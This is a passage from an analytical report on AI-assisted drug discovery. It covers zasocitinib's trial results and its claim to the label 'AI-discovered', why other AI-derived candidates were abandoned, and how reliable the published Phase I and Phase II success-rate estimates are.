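If the result is negative, B should bind more tightly than A. Typical errors are around one kilocalorie per mole, or about a factor of five in binding strength. That is accurate enough to rule out most bad compounds before anyone makes them in the laboratory. Chemists can run the same calculation on related proteins to look for compounds that bind only to TYK2.

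These simulations are slow, so researchers use machine learning to reduce the number they need to run. They usually simulate a small sample of the candidate molecules and train a model on the results. The model then gives quick estimates for thousands of others, and the researchers run full simulations only on the most promising. Nimbus combined simulation and machine learning to assess about 13,000 compounds.

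In laboratory tests, the resulting molecule, zasocitinib, is more than a million-fold selective for TYK2 over its three relatives, compared with about 87-fold for deucravacitinib (Stein Gold, 2026, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*). Takeda bought the drug for $4 billion at the end of 2022, before Phase III had begun (BioSpace, *Takeda's $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off*).

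### Zasocitinib's results

Takeda (2026) ran two Phase III trials in 21 countries, with 693 and 1,108 adults who had moderate to severe plaque psoriasis. Both were randomised and double-blind, and both compared zasocitinib with a placebo and with apremilast, an older psoriasis pill. These were the results after 16 weeks, with the smaller trial first in each cell:

| Share of patients with | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
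|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin | 71.4% / 69.2% | 32.1% / 29.7% | 10.7% / 12.6% |
| At least 90% improvement | 61.3% / 51.9% | 16.8% / 15.9% | 5.0% / 4.0% |
| 100% improvement | 33.4% / 25.2% | 2.9% / 4.3% | 0.7% / 1.1% |

The first row was one of two primary endpoints. The other was the share of patients whose psoriasis score improved by at least 75%. According to Practical Dermatology, this was 75.7% and 71.4% on zasocitinib, against about 12% on placebo. Responses were still improving at week 24, when 42.3% and 32.1% of patients had a 100% improvement. In the larger trial, more than 90% of the patients who had responded by week 40 and stayed on the drug kept their response to week 60.

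The effects are far too large to be due to chance, and the second trial reproduced the results of the first. Takeda paid for both trials and reported the results itself, but blinding and endpoints fixed in advance make it hard for a sponsor to manufacture a gap of nearly 60 percentage points.

Safety is less clear-cut. Takeda calls zasocitinib "generally well-tolerated", and the most common side effects were colds, other respiratory infections and acne. But over 16 weeks, 62.1% of patients on the drug had an adverse event, against 46.9% on placebo. Serious adverse events affected 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib, 1.5% on apremilast and under 1% on placebo. Takeda didn't specify in its summary what the serious events were or whether doctors attributed them to the drug. Few patients had serious events, but the FDA will presumably look at them closely.

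Takeda then compared zasocitinib directly with deucravacitinib. Patient Care Online (2026) describes a double-blind trial in which 606 adults took either 30 mg of zasocitinib or 6 mg of deucravacitinib once a day for 16 weeks. The primary endpoint was a 100% improvement in the psoriasis score, which means completely clear skin. Stein Gold, the trial's principal investigator, reports that 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib met it, against 13.9% on deucravacitinib. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 16 to 29 percentage points. About one more patient reached clear skin for every four or five who took zasocitinib instead of deucravacitinib.

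This trial comes unusually close to a controlled experiment on the quality of a molecule. Both drugs block the same target in the same disease, so the advantage of Nimbus's zasocitinib can't have come from a better choice of target. Stein Gold attributes it to selectivity and duration, since zasocitinib blocks interleukin-23 signalling for 24 hours and deucravacitinib for just under five. The two may be connected, because a drug that doesn't block the related enzymes can be given at a dose high enough to block TYK2 all day.

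The trial shows that Nimbus made a better molecule than deucravacitinib, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the software, because there was no comparison group of chemists working without the simulations. Nimbus also had the advantage of being second. The second drug against a target is often better than the first because its designers know what they have to beat, so a good team using conventional methods might also have improved on deucravacitinib.

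Zasocitinib's results also look weaker outside psoriasis. Takeda's *Business Report* (2026) describes a completed Phase II trial in ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, where the difference from placebo was "nominally significant" at one of the two doses. This usually means that the result passes the standard test before any correction for the number of comparisons. It's a reasonable early result, but much weaker than the ones in psoriasis. Since the molecule is the same, this fits the idea that much of zasocitinib's success comes from the match between the target and the disease.

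### The FDA's decision

Takeda's *Business Report* states that the FDA is reviewing zasocitinib under priority review, its faster track, and will decide in the fourth quarter of the company's 2026 fiscal year (January to March 2027). pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March as the expected date. The European Medicines Agency is also reviewing the drug.

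The FDA seems likely to approve the drug, because most applications succeed, this one includes three positive Phase III trials, and the FDA has already approved another drug that acts on the same target. The FDA could still ask for more safety data or restrict who can take the drug.

### Is zasocitinib an AI drug?

Zasocitinib meets the broad definition of an AI-discovered drug because machine learning helped to select the molecule from far more compounds than chemists would have made by hand.

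The case against starts with free energy perturbation, a physics-based method that calculates the forces between atoms from equations. Researchers fitted some of the constants in those equations to data, but the method doesn't learn from examples of successful drugs as a neural network does. In their 2023 account of the discovery, Leit, Greenwood and colleagues gave most of the credit to physics-based predictions. Machine learning made the search more efficient but played no part in choosing TYK2 or psoriasis. Nimbus might well have found the same molecule without it, at greater expense.

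Nimbus seems to agree, judging by its research head's reluctance to use the label. That reluctance deserves some weight because the label would bring Nimbus publicity. Takeda doesn't use it much either. Its *Business Report* presents zasocitinib as one of the company's three most important launches but doesn't mention the drug in a feature on four ways Takeda uses AI to discover and develop medicines. This omission is weaker evidence, since the feature is about Takeda's own research and Takeda bought zasocitinib from someone else.

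On balance, it is accurate to call zasocitinib "computer-designed" but a stretch to call it "AI-discovered." The drug is a clear success for anyone asking whether computation can replace laboratory work, whatever method the software used, but it should count for much less as evidence of what modern machine learning has added.

Forecasters who agree on every fact in this section could still give dates at least two years apart for the first approval of a new AI-discovered molecule, depending on whether they count zasocitinib as one. If it counts, the first approval will probably come by the end of March 2027. Otherwise, the first may be rentosertib, in 2029 or later, unless another candidate is approved sooner.

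Nimbus's drug has the stronger clinical proof but the weaker claim to AI discovery, and that's probably not a coincidence. Nimbus took a target that was already close to proven, which greatly improved its odds and left AI less to do. For rentosertib, Insilico had to be right about both the target and the molecule. Even if AI were equally good at choosing targets and designing molecules, drugs with familiar targets would tend to reach approval first and more often. Rentosertib's Phase III trial will be a much better test of whether AI can choose a target, although a failure would only make TNIK one of many failed IPF targets, nearly all of which were chosen by people.

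## Why were other AI drug candidates stopped?

Companies have abandoned at least nine other drugs that AI helped discover. Four did too little for patients, and in all four AI had chosen the target or the disease. Two had safety problems. One looked good in Phase II but failed in Phase III, one lost its market, and one can't be classified because its developer explained too little.

| Drug (company) | Disease | What AI chose | Furthest trial | Main reason for stopping |
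|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEN-2293 (BenevolentAI) | Eczema | Target | Phase IIa, 91 patients | Didn't work |
| REC-994 (Recursion) | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Disease | Phase II, 62 patients | Didn't work |
| REC-2282 (Recursion) | Inherited nerve tumours | Disease | Phase II | Didn't work |
| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | ALS | Target | Phase I, 54 patients | Didn't work, and many patients stopped early |
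| EXS-21546 (Exscientia) | Kidney and lung cancer | Molecule | Early trial, no results | Safety margin too narrow |
| SGR-2921 (Schrödinger) | Leukaemia | Molecule | Phase I | Two deaths |
| Ulotaront (Sumitomo) | Schizophrenia | Molecule | Two Phase III trials, 899 patients | No better than placebo |
| REC-3964 (Recursion) | *C. difficile* infection | Molecule | Phase II | Business decision |
| DSP-1181 (Exscientia and Sumitomo) | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Molecule | Phase I | Unclear |

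Choosing a single reason why each drug was stopped takes some judgement. When a drug doesn't help patients, the biological idea behind it is often wrong, but sometimes too little of the drug reaches the right part of the body.

### Drugs that didn't work

BEN-2293 was a cream that blocked three enzymes, all known targets for cancer drugs. BenevolentAI's software identified their role in itch and inflammation, according to MedCity News' *AI-Generated Drug Candidates Are Here, But Clinical Trial Wins Need More Time*. The company tested the cream against a placebo in 91 people with eczema. It was safe, which was the primary endpoint, but it didn't meet the trial's goals for reducing itch and inflammation. BenevolentAI announced the result in April 2023, then restructured and dropped the drug.

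Recursion's REC-994 has the best-documented history. It was meant to treat cerebral cavernous malformations, clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain that can bleed or cause seizures. Chris Gibson, who later ran Recursion, began the work as a graduate student at the University of Utah. His group switched off a disease-linked gene in human cells, photographed the cells, and used software to search for known compounds that made them look healthy again. The software matched an existing compound to the disease without anyone first choosing a drug target.

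In the Phase II trial, doctors at 16 sites randomly assigned 62 patients to 400 mg of REC-994 a day, 200 mg a day or a placebo for a year, and a blinded extension followed. According to the registry entry, *The Symptomatic Cerebral Cavernous Malformation Trial of REC-994 (SYCAMORE)*, the patients, their carers and the investigators did not know which treatment each patient was taking.

The first results, released in September 2024, showed that REC-994 had met its primary endpoint, which was again safety. Scans showed a trend towards smaller lesions at the higher dose, but neither patients nor doctors reported any improvement, according to BioSpace's *Recursion Reports Thin Mid-Stage Efficacy Data for Rare Brain Disease Therapy*. Recursion said it was "encouraged", and in February 2025 it reported that lesions had shrunk in 50% of patients on 400 mg and 28% of those on placebo.

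With about 20 patients per group, the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from roughly −7 to +51 percentage points, which includes zero. The 200 mg group looked much like the placebo group.

The extension was a better test because patients who had been on placebo switched to 400 mg. They should have begun to improve if the drug worked, but they didn't. Patients who had taken 400 mg from the start also lost their earlier gains. Recursion told patients that the results were "unfortunately similar to what we might expect without any treatment", in a statement reproduced in Alliance to Cure Cavernous Malformation's *Recursion's REC-994* (2025). Rentosertib's encouraging lung result, like the evidence for REC-994 in early 2025, comes from a secondary measure at the highest of several doses in a small trial.

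Recursion dropped REC-2282 on the same day in May 2025. Its screens had matched this drug, another existing compound, to neurofibromatosis type 2, an inherited condition that causes tumours on nerves. Phase II trials often include a futility check, which stops a drug that has little chance of succeeding. Recursion (2025) reported that the 40 mg group passed this check but the 60 mg group and the combined groups did not. A drug that works usually does at least as well at the higher dose, so the 40 mg result was probably luck. Few tumours shrank much at either dose.

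Verge Genomics used AI to look for the causes of ALS, a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Its software picked out an enzyme called PIKfyve, and its drug VRG50635 greatly reduced the death of these nerve cells in the laboratory, according to *Sensitivity of Digital Clinical Biomarker Endpoints to Detect Disease Progression*. Horak notes in *Verge Starts First-in-human Trial of Its Novel PIKfyve Inhibitor for ALS* that a "landmark 2018 study" had also identified PIKfyve, so the target wasn't exclusively an AI discovery.

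The first Phase I trial tested safety and dosing, and found no serious side effects. It didn't test whether blocking the target slows a disease, so the results couldn't validate Verge's method of finding targets, though the company's chief medical officer, Diego Cadavid, told Clinical Trials Arena that they "further validate the novel approach."

Verge then enrolled 54 people with ALS in a trial with no placebo group. Doctors tracked patients for eight weeks without the drug, then started them on 400 mg and raised the dose every eight weeks, to 600 and then 800 mg. Fifty patients started treatment, and about a third of them stopped before reaching 600 mg. Verge's vice president of operations told Fierce Biotech that the drug failed a prespecified efficacy analysis (*Verge Genomics drops sole clinical candidate in return to AI drug discovery*). Because so many patients stopped early, the trial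 is weaker evidence against PIKfyve as a target than the REC-994 extension is against REC-994. A drug that has the same target but is easier to tolerate might do better.

### Safety margins

EXS-21546 was Exscientia's most advanced in-house drug when the company went public in 2021. It blocked a receptor that tumours use to hold back the immune system. Scientists already knew about the receptor, so Exscientia used AI to design the molecule. The company stopped the programme in October 2023, saying it would be hard to reach a suitable therapeutic index, the range of doses high enough to work but low enough to be safe.

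Exscientia also cited data from competitors. Two months earlier, Arcus Biosciences had given up on a prostate cancer drug with the same target after an analysis found that it was unlikely to help patients enough. This suggests that the target was at least part of the problem. If a tumour responds only when a drug blocks nearly all of the receptor, even a well-designed molecule will need a high dose. Exscientia's trial ended without results, so it can't confirm this explanation.

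The software company Schrödinger designed SGR-2921 with the same kind of physics-based simulation that it and Nimbus used for zasocitinib. The drug blocks CDC7, an enzyme that cells need to copy their DNA. Schrödinger tested it in people with acute myeloid leukaemia that had returned or resisted treatment, and stopped in August 2025 after two deaths that it thought the drug had contributed to. The company had seen early signs that the drug was active against the leukaemia, but didn't think it could safely combine the drug with other treatments.

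Patients in such trials are very ill, so doctors often can't easily tell whether a drug caused a death. But healthy dividing cells also need the protein CDC7, so a molecule that blocked only CDC7 could still be dangerous. Simulations of binding can help chemists avoid hitting other proteins, but they don't show how much of the target protein a patient can do without.

### Ulotaront and the placebo response

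Sumitomo and its partner PsychoGenics found ulotaront by testing compounds on mice. PsychoGenics gives a mouse a compound, films the animal, and uses computer vision to turn its behaviour into millions of data points. Scientists then select the compounds that produce the behaviour they want. Ulotaront was chosen this way, and researchers worked out only later that it acts mainly on a receptor called TAAR1.

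The main measure in the trials was a standard scale of schizophrenia symptoms, on which a larger fall means a greater improvement.

| Trial | Patients | Average fall on ulotaront | Average fall on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase II, 4 weeks | 245 | 17.2 points | 9.7 points |
| First Phase III, 6 weeks | 435 | 16.9 and 19.6 (two doses) | 19.3 points |
| Second Phase III, 6 weeks | 464 | 16.4 and 18.1 (two doses) | 14.3 points |

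The high placebo response that Sumitomo blamed can't be the whole explanation, although patients on placebo did improve much more in Phase III than in Phase II. Ulotaront beat placebo by 7.5 points in Phase II. If it had done the same in Phase III, patients taking it would have improved by about 27 points in the first trial and 22 in the second, but they improved by only 16 to 20.

The explanation could still be right. Patients may be able to improve only so much in six weeks, whatever they take. Doctors may also have scored some patients as more ill than they were to get them into the trials, and those scores would then have fallen on any treatment. The second trial's results somewhat favoured ulotaront, so the drug may have a small effect.

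Alternatively, the Phase II placebo group may have done unusually badly, making an ineffective drug look good. Roche stopped Phase II trials of its own TAAR1 schizophrenia drug early because they were unlikely to succeed, which gives this explanation some support. The trial results fit either a weak drug or an ineffective one. It seems unlikely that the drug was strong and its effect was hidden because the placebo group did unusually well.

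### A business decision and an unexplained stop

REC-3964 is the clearest example on the list of a drug stopped for business reasons. Recursion developed it to stop *C. difficile*, a gut infection, from coming back. Recursion said that by 2025 newer treatments had cut recurrence to about 5%, which left little need for another drug. It offered to license REC-3964 to other companies.

Exscientia and Sumitomo announced DSP-1181 in 2020 after less than 12 months of early research. Niazi notes that they discontinued it after Phase I "despite a favorable safety profile". Sumitomo said only that the results didn't meet its criteria. The results haven't been published, so nobody outside the companies can tell why they fell short. The drug might have reached too low a level in the body or had too little effect on the brain, or Sumitomo might have set strict criteria because it had better uses for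 the money.

### Recursion's newer results

In 2026 Recursion also had its best clinical news so far, from REC-4881, a former Takeda cancer drug. This was another case of using AI to choose the disease rather than the molecule. Recursion's screens matched the drug to familial adenomatous polyposis (FAP), an inherited disease that fills the gut with polyps and usually leads to cancer without surgery. FAP has no approved drug treatment.

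In the first results, from May 2025, polyp burden fell by a median of 43% in six patients, although one of them got substantially worse. *Recursion's AI-selected MEK drug cuts FAP polyp burden in small trial* (Buntz, 2025) reported the same median in 12 patients aged 55 and over. Recursion (2026) reported a median reduction of 53% by week 25, after about 12 weeks off the drug. About 16% of patients had a severe side effect.

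Recursion (2025) called this the "first clinical validation" of its AI platform, which is too strong a claim for a result from 12 patients with no placebo group. Still, polyps in FAP don't normally shrink by half on their own, and a patient's expectations are unlikely to affect polyps as much as a symptom score. The evidence is better than it was for REC-994 at a similar stage.

The FDA has since agreed to the design of a Phase III trial, which Recursion plans to start in the second half of 2027, according to *Recursion Secures FDA Alignment on Phase 3 Design for AI-Discovered FAP Drug* (Griffith, 2026). The trial will use a new primary measure based on polyps.

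It is too early to judge Recursion's other current drugs. Its platform helped find the target and design the molecule for REC-1245, a cancer drug that had caused no dose-limiting side effects in 16 patients by May 2026. According to Recursion (2026), REC-7735, designed for a well-known breast cancer mutation, took ten months and 242 compounds to go from the first promising molecule to a drug candidate. It was due to enter its first trial by the end of the year. Initial data on another cancer drug, REC-3565, are now expected in the first half of 2027 instead of late 2026.

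### Which failures was AI supposed to prevent?

BenevolentAI, Verge and Recursion promoted AI as a way to find better biological ideas. Trials of BEN-2293, REC-994, REC-2282 and VRG50635 tested those ideas directly, and none of the drugs helped patients enough for development to continue. These failures are the most damaging on the list because lack of efficacy is also the most common reason ordinary drugs fail in Phase II.

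The AI companies also promised safer molecules. Software can now screen out many compounds that would damage the liver or hit the wrong protein. This has presumably kept some toxic drugs from reaching patients, though a list of failures doesn't include those successes. But for EXS-21546 and SGR-2921, at least some of the trouble may have come from blocking the intended target, which better chemistry can't fix.

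AI companies said much less about placebo responses. Better patient selection could help, but the software used to discover ulotaront had only analysed mice. It could measure their behaviour far more precisely than a person could, but this didn't make mouse behaviour a better guide to schizophrenia.

Recursion lost the market for REC-3964 partly because other treatments improved while it was developing the drug. Speed was one of AI's main selling points, and a company that reached patients three years sooner would face this problem less often.

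New biological ideas fail more often than proven ones, whether a person or an AI proposed them, so the list doesn't show that AI chooses targets worse than people do. Some of the software was also old. The search that led to REC-994 began in the early 2010s, so its failure is very weak evidence about what a 2026 model could do.

### Don't most drugs fail anyway?

About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Andrew Hedin, a health investor at Bessemer Venture Partners, told MedCity News that it had "always been unrealistic" to expect AI to bring 100% success. Hussein Jaafar, an industry consultant, said that dozens or hundreds of AI-assisted drugs would have to go through trials before anyone could judge whether AI had helped.

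They are right that the table can't establish a failure rate. Its entries were chosen because they failed, so it would look much the same whether AI drugs succeeded 5% or 50% of the time. To learn anything about the rate, one has to choose a group of drugs before looking at their results.

Recursion took four drugs from its own cell-image screens to Phase II: REC-994, REC-2282, REC-3964 and REC-4881. Only REC-4881 is on course for Phase III. If each drug had an ordinary 30% chance of advancing, exactly one of the four would do so about 41% of the time. If AI had doubled that chance to 60%, this would happen about 15% of the time. The result favours no improvement over a doubled chance by a little under three to one. That should move a forecaster somewhat, but a second success would have made the result favour the doubled chance instead.

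The reply also fits badly with how the companies market themselves. After the 2025 cuts, a Recursion spokesperson told Rogelberg that the industry's 90% failure rate was "not acceptable when patients are waiting". A company that promises to beat that rate can reasonably ask for more time, but failing at the same rate still counts against it.

Of the eight drugs with a usable explanation, five didn't work well enough (counting ulotaront) and two had safety problems. That is close to the usual mix in Phase II. Eight drugs from different phases can't support a precise comparison, but there is no sign yet that AI has removed either cause.

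### How company wording distorts the count

Recursion said in the summary at the top of its May 2025 results that it was "deprioritizing" three clinical programmes after a "strategic, data-driven review". It explained only further down that two of the drugs hadn't worked. Its statement to patients the same day was much plainer. The company's shares fell 13.4% that day, according to Pharmaceutical Technology.

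Exscientia described ending EXS-21546 as a "strategic decision" to move resources to lower-risk programmes. The company didn't call the drug a failure, because the trial never reported results. Verge told a reporter that VRG50635 had failed an efficacy analysis, but the trial registry lists the reason for stopping as "lack of risk-benefit data", which sounds as though the trial had merely ended too soon.

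Sometimes the soft wording is accurate and not a euphemism for failure. Recursion announced a "strategic pause" for a cancer drug called REC-4539 in the same May 2025 update, then dosed the first patient in April 2026.

The wording matters because people who calculate success rates often rely on press releases and registries. Some leave out drugs that a company dropped for business reasons, on the grounds that the trial didn't test them. Counting all four of Recursion's Phase II drugs gives a success rate of 25%. Leaving out REC-3964, which is a fair exclusion, raises it to 33%. Someone who accepts "prioritisation" as the reason the other three drugs were dropped would count only REC-4881 and get 100%.

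The choice of endpoint causes a similar problem. REC-994 met its primary endpoint, which was safety, and Citeline reported the result under the headline *Recursion's REC-994 Passes Phase II, But Needs To Find Right Dosage*. BEN-2293 and ulotaront also met their primary endpoints in Phase II. All three drugs therefore passed Phase II by that measure, but only ulotaront passed if the measure is whether the company started the next phase. None has since been convincingly shown to work in the disease it was tested in.

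VRG50635 passed a safety trial and then failed in patients, so it could count as either a success or a failure in Phase I. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) treats it as an early-stage setback, but it would be a success in a count of completed safety trials.

Even a drug's current status can mislead. In May 2026 Recursion licensed REC-994 to the Alliance to Cure Cavernous Malformation, the patient charity whose members had taken part in the trial. According to *REC-994 Assets Transferred*, the charity will study the stored samples to find out who responded and why, and will test the drug in combination with other medicines in its laboratory. That seems a good use of the data, but a database that records only whether someone is still working on a drug could now list REC-994 as active.

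## Do AI-discovered drugs pass clinical trials more often than others?

AI-discovered drugs probably pass Phase I more often than other drugs, although some of the reported advantage comes from how people count. There is too little evidence to tell for Phase II, where the most widely quoted success rate for AI drugs is based on ten drugs.

Counting how many drugs on a list succeeded can give an estimate of the success rate, which a collection of failures can't. But someone has to decide which drugs belong on the list and which of them succeeded.

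### The first count

Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises drug companies, produced the first count, which Jayatunga and colleagues published in *Drug Discovery Today* in June 2024. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, a short BCG notice by Meier, Markey and van Langen, describes the work as a "first analysis" of the pipelines of AI-native biotechnology companies, meaning those built around AI from the start.

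According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* (Lopes, Coletti and colleagues, 2025), a BCG team reviewed the pipelines of more than 100 AI drug discovery companies and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. About half of the trials were in cancer.

The team defined "AI-discovered" broadly, counting small molecules, biological drugs and vaccines that AI had discovered, existing drugs that AI had matched to a new disease, and compounds aimed at a target that AI had found. A molecule designed entirely by chemists could therefore qualify if AI had picked its target.

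Most of the 75 had no result to count yet. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67 were still in trials in 2023. By the end of that year, 24 had completed Phase I, according to the review *Redefining drug discovery*, and the BCG team classed 21 of these as successes. Ten had Phase II results, and four of those were successes. The team reported success rates of 80 to 90% for Phase I and about 40% for Phase II.

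### How much can 24 drugs tell us, or ten?

Suppose AI-discovered drugs have some true chance of passing each phase. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of it, and a confidence interval shows how rough. The Wilson interval suits small samples. It contains every true success rate that could fairly easily have produced the observed result. If $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ the number of drugs, the 95% interval is

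$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

(The simpler formula that most people learn first would put the top of the Phase I range slightly above 100%.)

For 21 successes out of 24, the interval runs from about 69% to 96%. Commentators usually compare the BCG result with an industry average of 40 to 65%, and the whole interval lies above that range. Its lower end is also just above 66.5%, the highest Phase I rate among the older baselines that Wong and colleagues reprinted or calculated. That rate comes from an earlier study, which covered 2003 to 2011 and counted each drug only in its lead disease. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole Phase I advantage.

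With 4 of 10 AI-discovered drugs passing Phase II, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 17% to 69%. The data are compatible with AI-discovered drugs failing Phase II much more often than ordinary ones, and also with AI having doubled their chances of passing.

Both intervals account only for chance. They are calculated as if the drugs were a fair sample and their results were independent, but the results aren't quite independent when one company's software produced several of the drugs. If the list left out failures, adding more drugs chosen the same way would narrow the intervals without correcting the bias.

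### Newer counts

The best newer evidence comes from the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026*. Roland reports that AI-enabled programmes at small companies had a Phase I success rate of 75% over the most recent three years, a "substantial advantage" over comparable programmes without AI. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well. Too few AI programmes had moved on from Phase III to analyse.

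IQVIA's researchers improved on the BCG count by checking that AI had been involved in each programme, instead of relying on companies' own labels. They also compared AI programmes with others at companies of the same type and size, whereas commentators usually compare the BCG figures with an average for the whole industry.

But Roland gives neither the comparison rate nor the number of programmes, and describes the group only as "relatively small". If 15 of 20 programmes passed, the 95% interval would run from 53% to 89%; if 45 of 60 passed, it would run from 63% to 84%. Either way, IQVIA's 75% is compatible with the BCG result, though the BCG estimate of 87.5% was probably a bit high.

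The IQVIA Institute lists "increased success rates among AI-driven programs" as a key finding of the report, but this is true only of Phase I. Roland notes that industry-wide success rates hadn't changed from the year before.

Roland points out that a company can raise its Phase I success rate by letting weak drugs through, but those drugs should fail in Phase II and lower the success rate there. IQVIA didn't see such a drop. If AI programmes pass Phase I more often and do as well as other drugs in Phase II, more of them reach Phase III. At the 2006–2015 industry average rates, about 19 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase I reach Phase III. Raising the Phase I rate to 75% and leaving the Phase II rate unchanged would make it 23. That would be a useful improvement, though much smaller than AI companies have promised.

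PitchBook's figures look like another confirmation, but they are the BCG figures again. In *2026 Healthcare Outlook* (2025), Wright, DeGagne and colleagues cite an 80 to 90% success rate in Phase I and 40% in Phase II, and their footnote gives the BCG paper as the source. They add a projection, in which a drug's chance of getting from Phase I to approval rises from 7.9% to 17.7%:

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.92 ≈ 0.177

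Much of the increase comes from assuming, based on those ten drugs, that the Phase II rate will rise from 29% to 40%. If the Phase II rate stayed at 29% and the rest of the projection came true, the chance of approval would be 12.8%. Wright and colleagues still conclude that the data justify the high valuations of AI drug companies, which they put at about twice those of other companies.

BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* then repeated the numbers as "PitchBook's early analysis" and didn't mention BCG. It also reported that AI-focused companies had completed "just 10 clinical trials so far", but ten was the number of drugs with Phase II results. A reader of all three publications could easily think that three groups had done separate counts and agreed.

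A separate count of cancer drugs came out in 2026 through the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO). According to the software vendor IntuitionLabs, it covered 117 AI-enabled candidates at 63 companies, of which 60 had completed Phase I and eight had completed Phase II. We can't calculate a success rate from these figures because they don't show how many of the completed trials succeeded. They do show how few AI drugs have finished Phase II in cancer, the disease area where AI companies are most active.

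### Why might AI drugs do better in Phase I?

AI may design better molecules, which is the explanation AI companies would like to be true. It is plausible because chemists already use software to predict the properties that Phase I mostly tests, such as toxicity. Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, read the BCG results this way, arguing that Phase I depends mainly on the molecule, which AI can improve, while Phase II depends on whether the target matters in the disease, which AI hasn't made much easier to predict. They call this the most natural interpretation but add that the data don't establish it.

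Wright and colleagues instead suggest that the Phase I advantage may reflect "improved target selection". This explanation fits the data less well, because better targets might avoid some toxicity, but most of their benefit should appear in Phase II.

#### Familiar targets

Another possibility is that AI companies chose easier problems. *AI in small-molecule drug discovery*, an earlier study of 24 AI-native companies by Jayatunga, Xie and colleagues, found that the companies often worked on well-established classes of target. More than 60% of the targets they disclosed were enzymes, such as kinases, though detailed target information was available for only about a quarter of the programmes. Singhera and colleagues cite Bender and colleagues for the view that established biology helps explain the Phase I success.

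If a dozen companies have already given people drugs that block a certain protein, researchers know roughly what blocking it does to a healthy person. A new drug that blocks the same protein is less likely to cause unexpected safety problems in Phase I, whether or not AI designed it.

A target can belong to a familiar class and still be unproven in the disease being treated. Rentosertib's target, for example, is a kinase but was unproven in lung scarring. A familiar class mostly makes the chemistry easier. A target that other drugs have already proven in patients should also improve a drug's chances in Phase II.

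Jayatunga and colleagues replied that familiar biology doesn't explain all of the Phase I advantage. The Phase II results give their reply some support, because drugs aimed mainly at proven targets should also have beaten the average in Phase II, and the AI companies' drugs didn't clearly do so. But if their targets really were easier than usual, an average Phase II result would be a little disappointing. A good test would compare AI-designed molecules with conventional ones aimed at the same targets, as Takeda did for one pair of drugs when it tested zasocitinib against deucravacitinib.

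#### Existing drugs

The BCG list included existing drugs that AI had matched to a new disease. Many of these had already been through safety tests in people, so they were more likely to pass Phase I for reasons unrelated to AI.

How much this matters depends on how many of the 24 were existing drugs. If six were, and all six passed, then 15 of the other 18 passed, which is still 83%. If 12 were, and all 12 passed, then 9 of the other 12 passed, which is 75%, with an interval from 47% to 91%. We could then no longer distinguish the advantage from luck. Twelve is plausible, because existing drugs dominated the AI pipeline before 2020, and a drug that had finished Phase I by the end of 2023 was likely to be one of the older ones.

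This is less of a problem for IQVIA's count, in which only a small portion of the programmes used AI to choose the disease.

#### What companies report

Niazi (2026), in *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, points out that people apply the label "AI-discovered" unevenly and that companies report most of the outcomes themselves. Stańczak and Niazi similarly note that the BCG count depends on voluntary disclosure, which favours success. They also note that the label covers everything from a drug for which software filtered some compounds late in the process to one that a generative model designed from scratch. A company can stress the software's role once a drug is doing well and play it down if the drug fails.

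Dropped programmes could also be missing altogether, because companies tend to remove abandoned drugs from their published pipelines, and companies that have closed no longer publish one. Eight missing Phase I failures would lower the BCG rate to 21 out of 32, or 66%, and 16 would lower it to about 52%, the industry average that PitchBook uses. Three or four missing failures is quite believable, but 16 seems too many, since companies have to register their trials and a determined researcher can find the ones they no longer mention.

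#### A mismatched baseline

Most industry baselines measure how many drugs moved on to the next phase. The BCG count instead starts with 24 drugs that had completed Phase I. If a company stops a trial halfway, the drug counts as a failure in the usual baseline but may not appear among completed trials.

The two measures also differ for drugs that finish their trials. DSP-1181, which Niazi's 2025 review describes as safe in Phase I, went no further, so it counts as a success on BCG's measure but a failure on the industry's usual one. If five of BCG's 21 successes had stopped in the same way, the success rate on the usual measure would be 16 out of 24, or 67%.

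The mix of diseases pushes in the opposite direction. Singhera and colleagues report that 64.7% of cancer programmes failed in Phase I between 2017 and 2025, so only about 35% passed. Suppose half of the 24 AI drugs were for cancer and the other half had a 65% chance of passing. An ordinary set of drugs with that mix would produce about 12 successes, and the BCG team counted 21. Allowing for the diseases therefore makes the AI drugs look better. (The half-and-half split comes from the whole list of 75, and may not hold for the 24.)

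#### Adding these up

None of these problems seems large enough to explain the advantage alone, but several together could. Removing six existing drugs that all passed would leave 15 passes out of 18. If two of those 15 never went on to Phase II, and three failures are missing from the list, the rate falls to 13 out of 21, or 62%, which is about average. These adjustments are guesses, but none is extreme.

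IQVIA's comparison is the main reason to think that some of the advantage is real. It compared AI and non-AI programmes from similar companies, so most counting problems should affect both groups about equally. But Roland doesn't mention matching programmes by disease or by how well researchers understood the target, and differences in either could explain part of the gap. The evidence favours a real advantage in Phase I, but the size of that advantage is very uncertain.

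### Is 40% in Phase II good?

People have described the same four successes out of ten both as average and as a clear improvement. Wright and colleagues write that 40% is "in line with historical averages", but their table lists it as a 38% improvement on the current rate of 29%. BioSpace reported that 40% "still tops" the industry average.

The difference comes entirely from the choice of baseline. The last column shows how often at least four out of ten ordinary drugs would pass if each had the baseline chance.

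| Phase II baseline | Success rate | 4 out of 10 looks | Chance of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer programmes, 2017–2025 | 21% | nearly twice as good | 14% |
| Every pairing of drug and disease, 2011–2020 | 29% | better | 32% |
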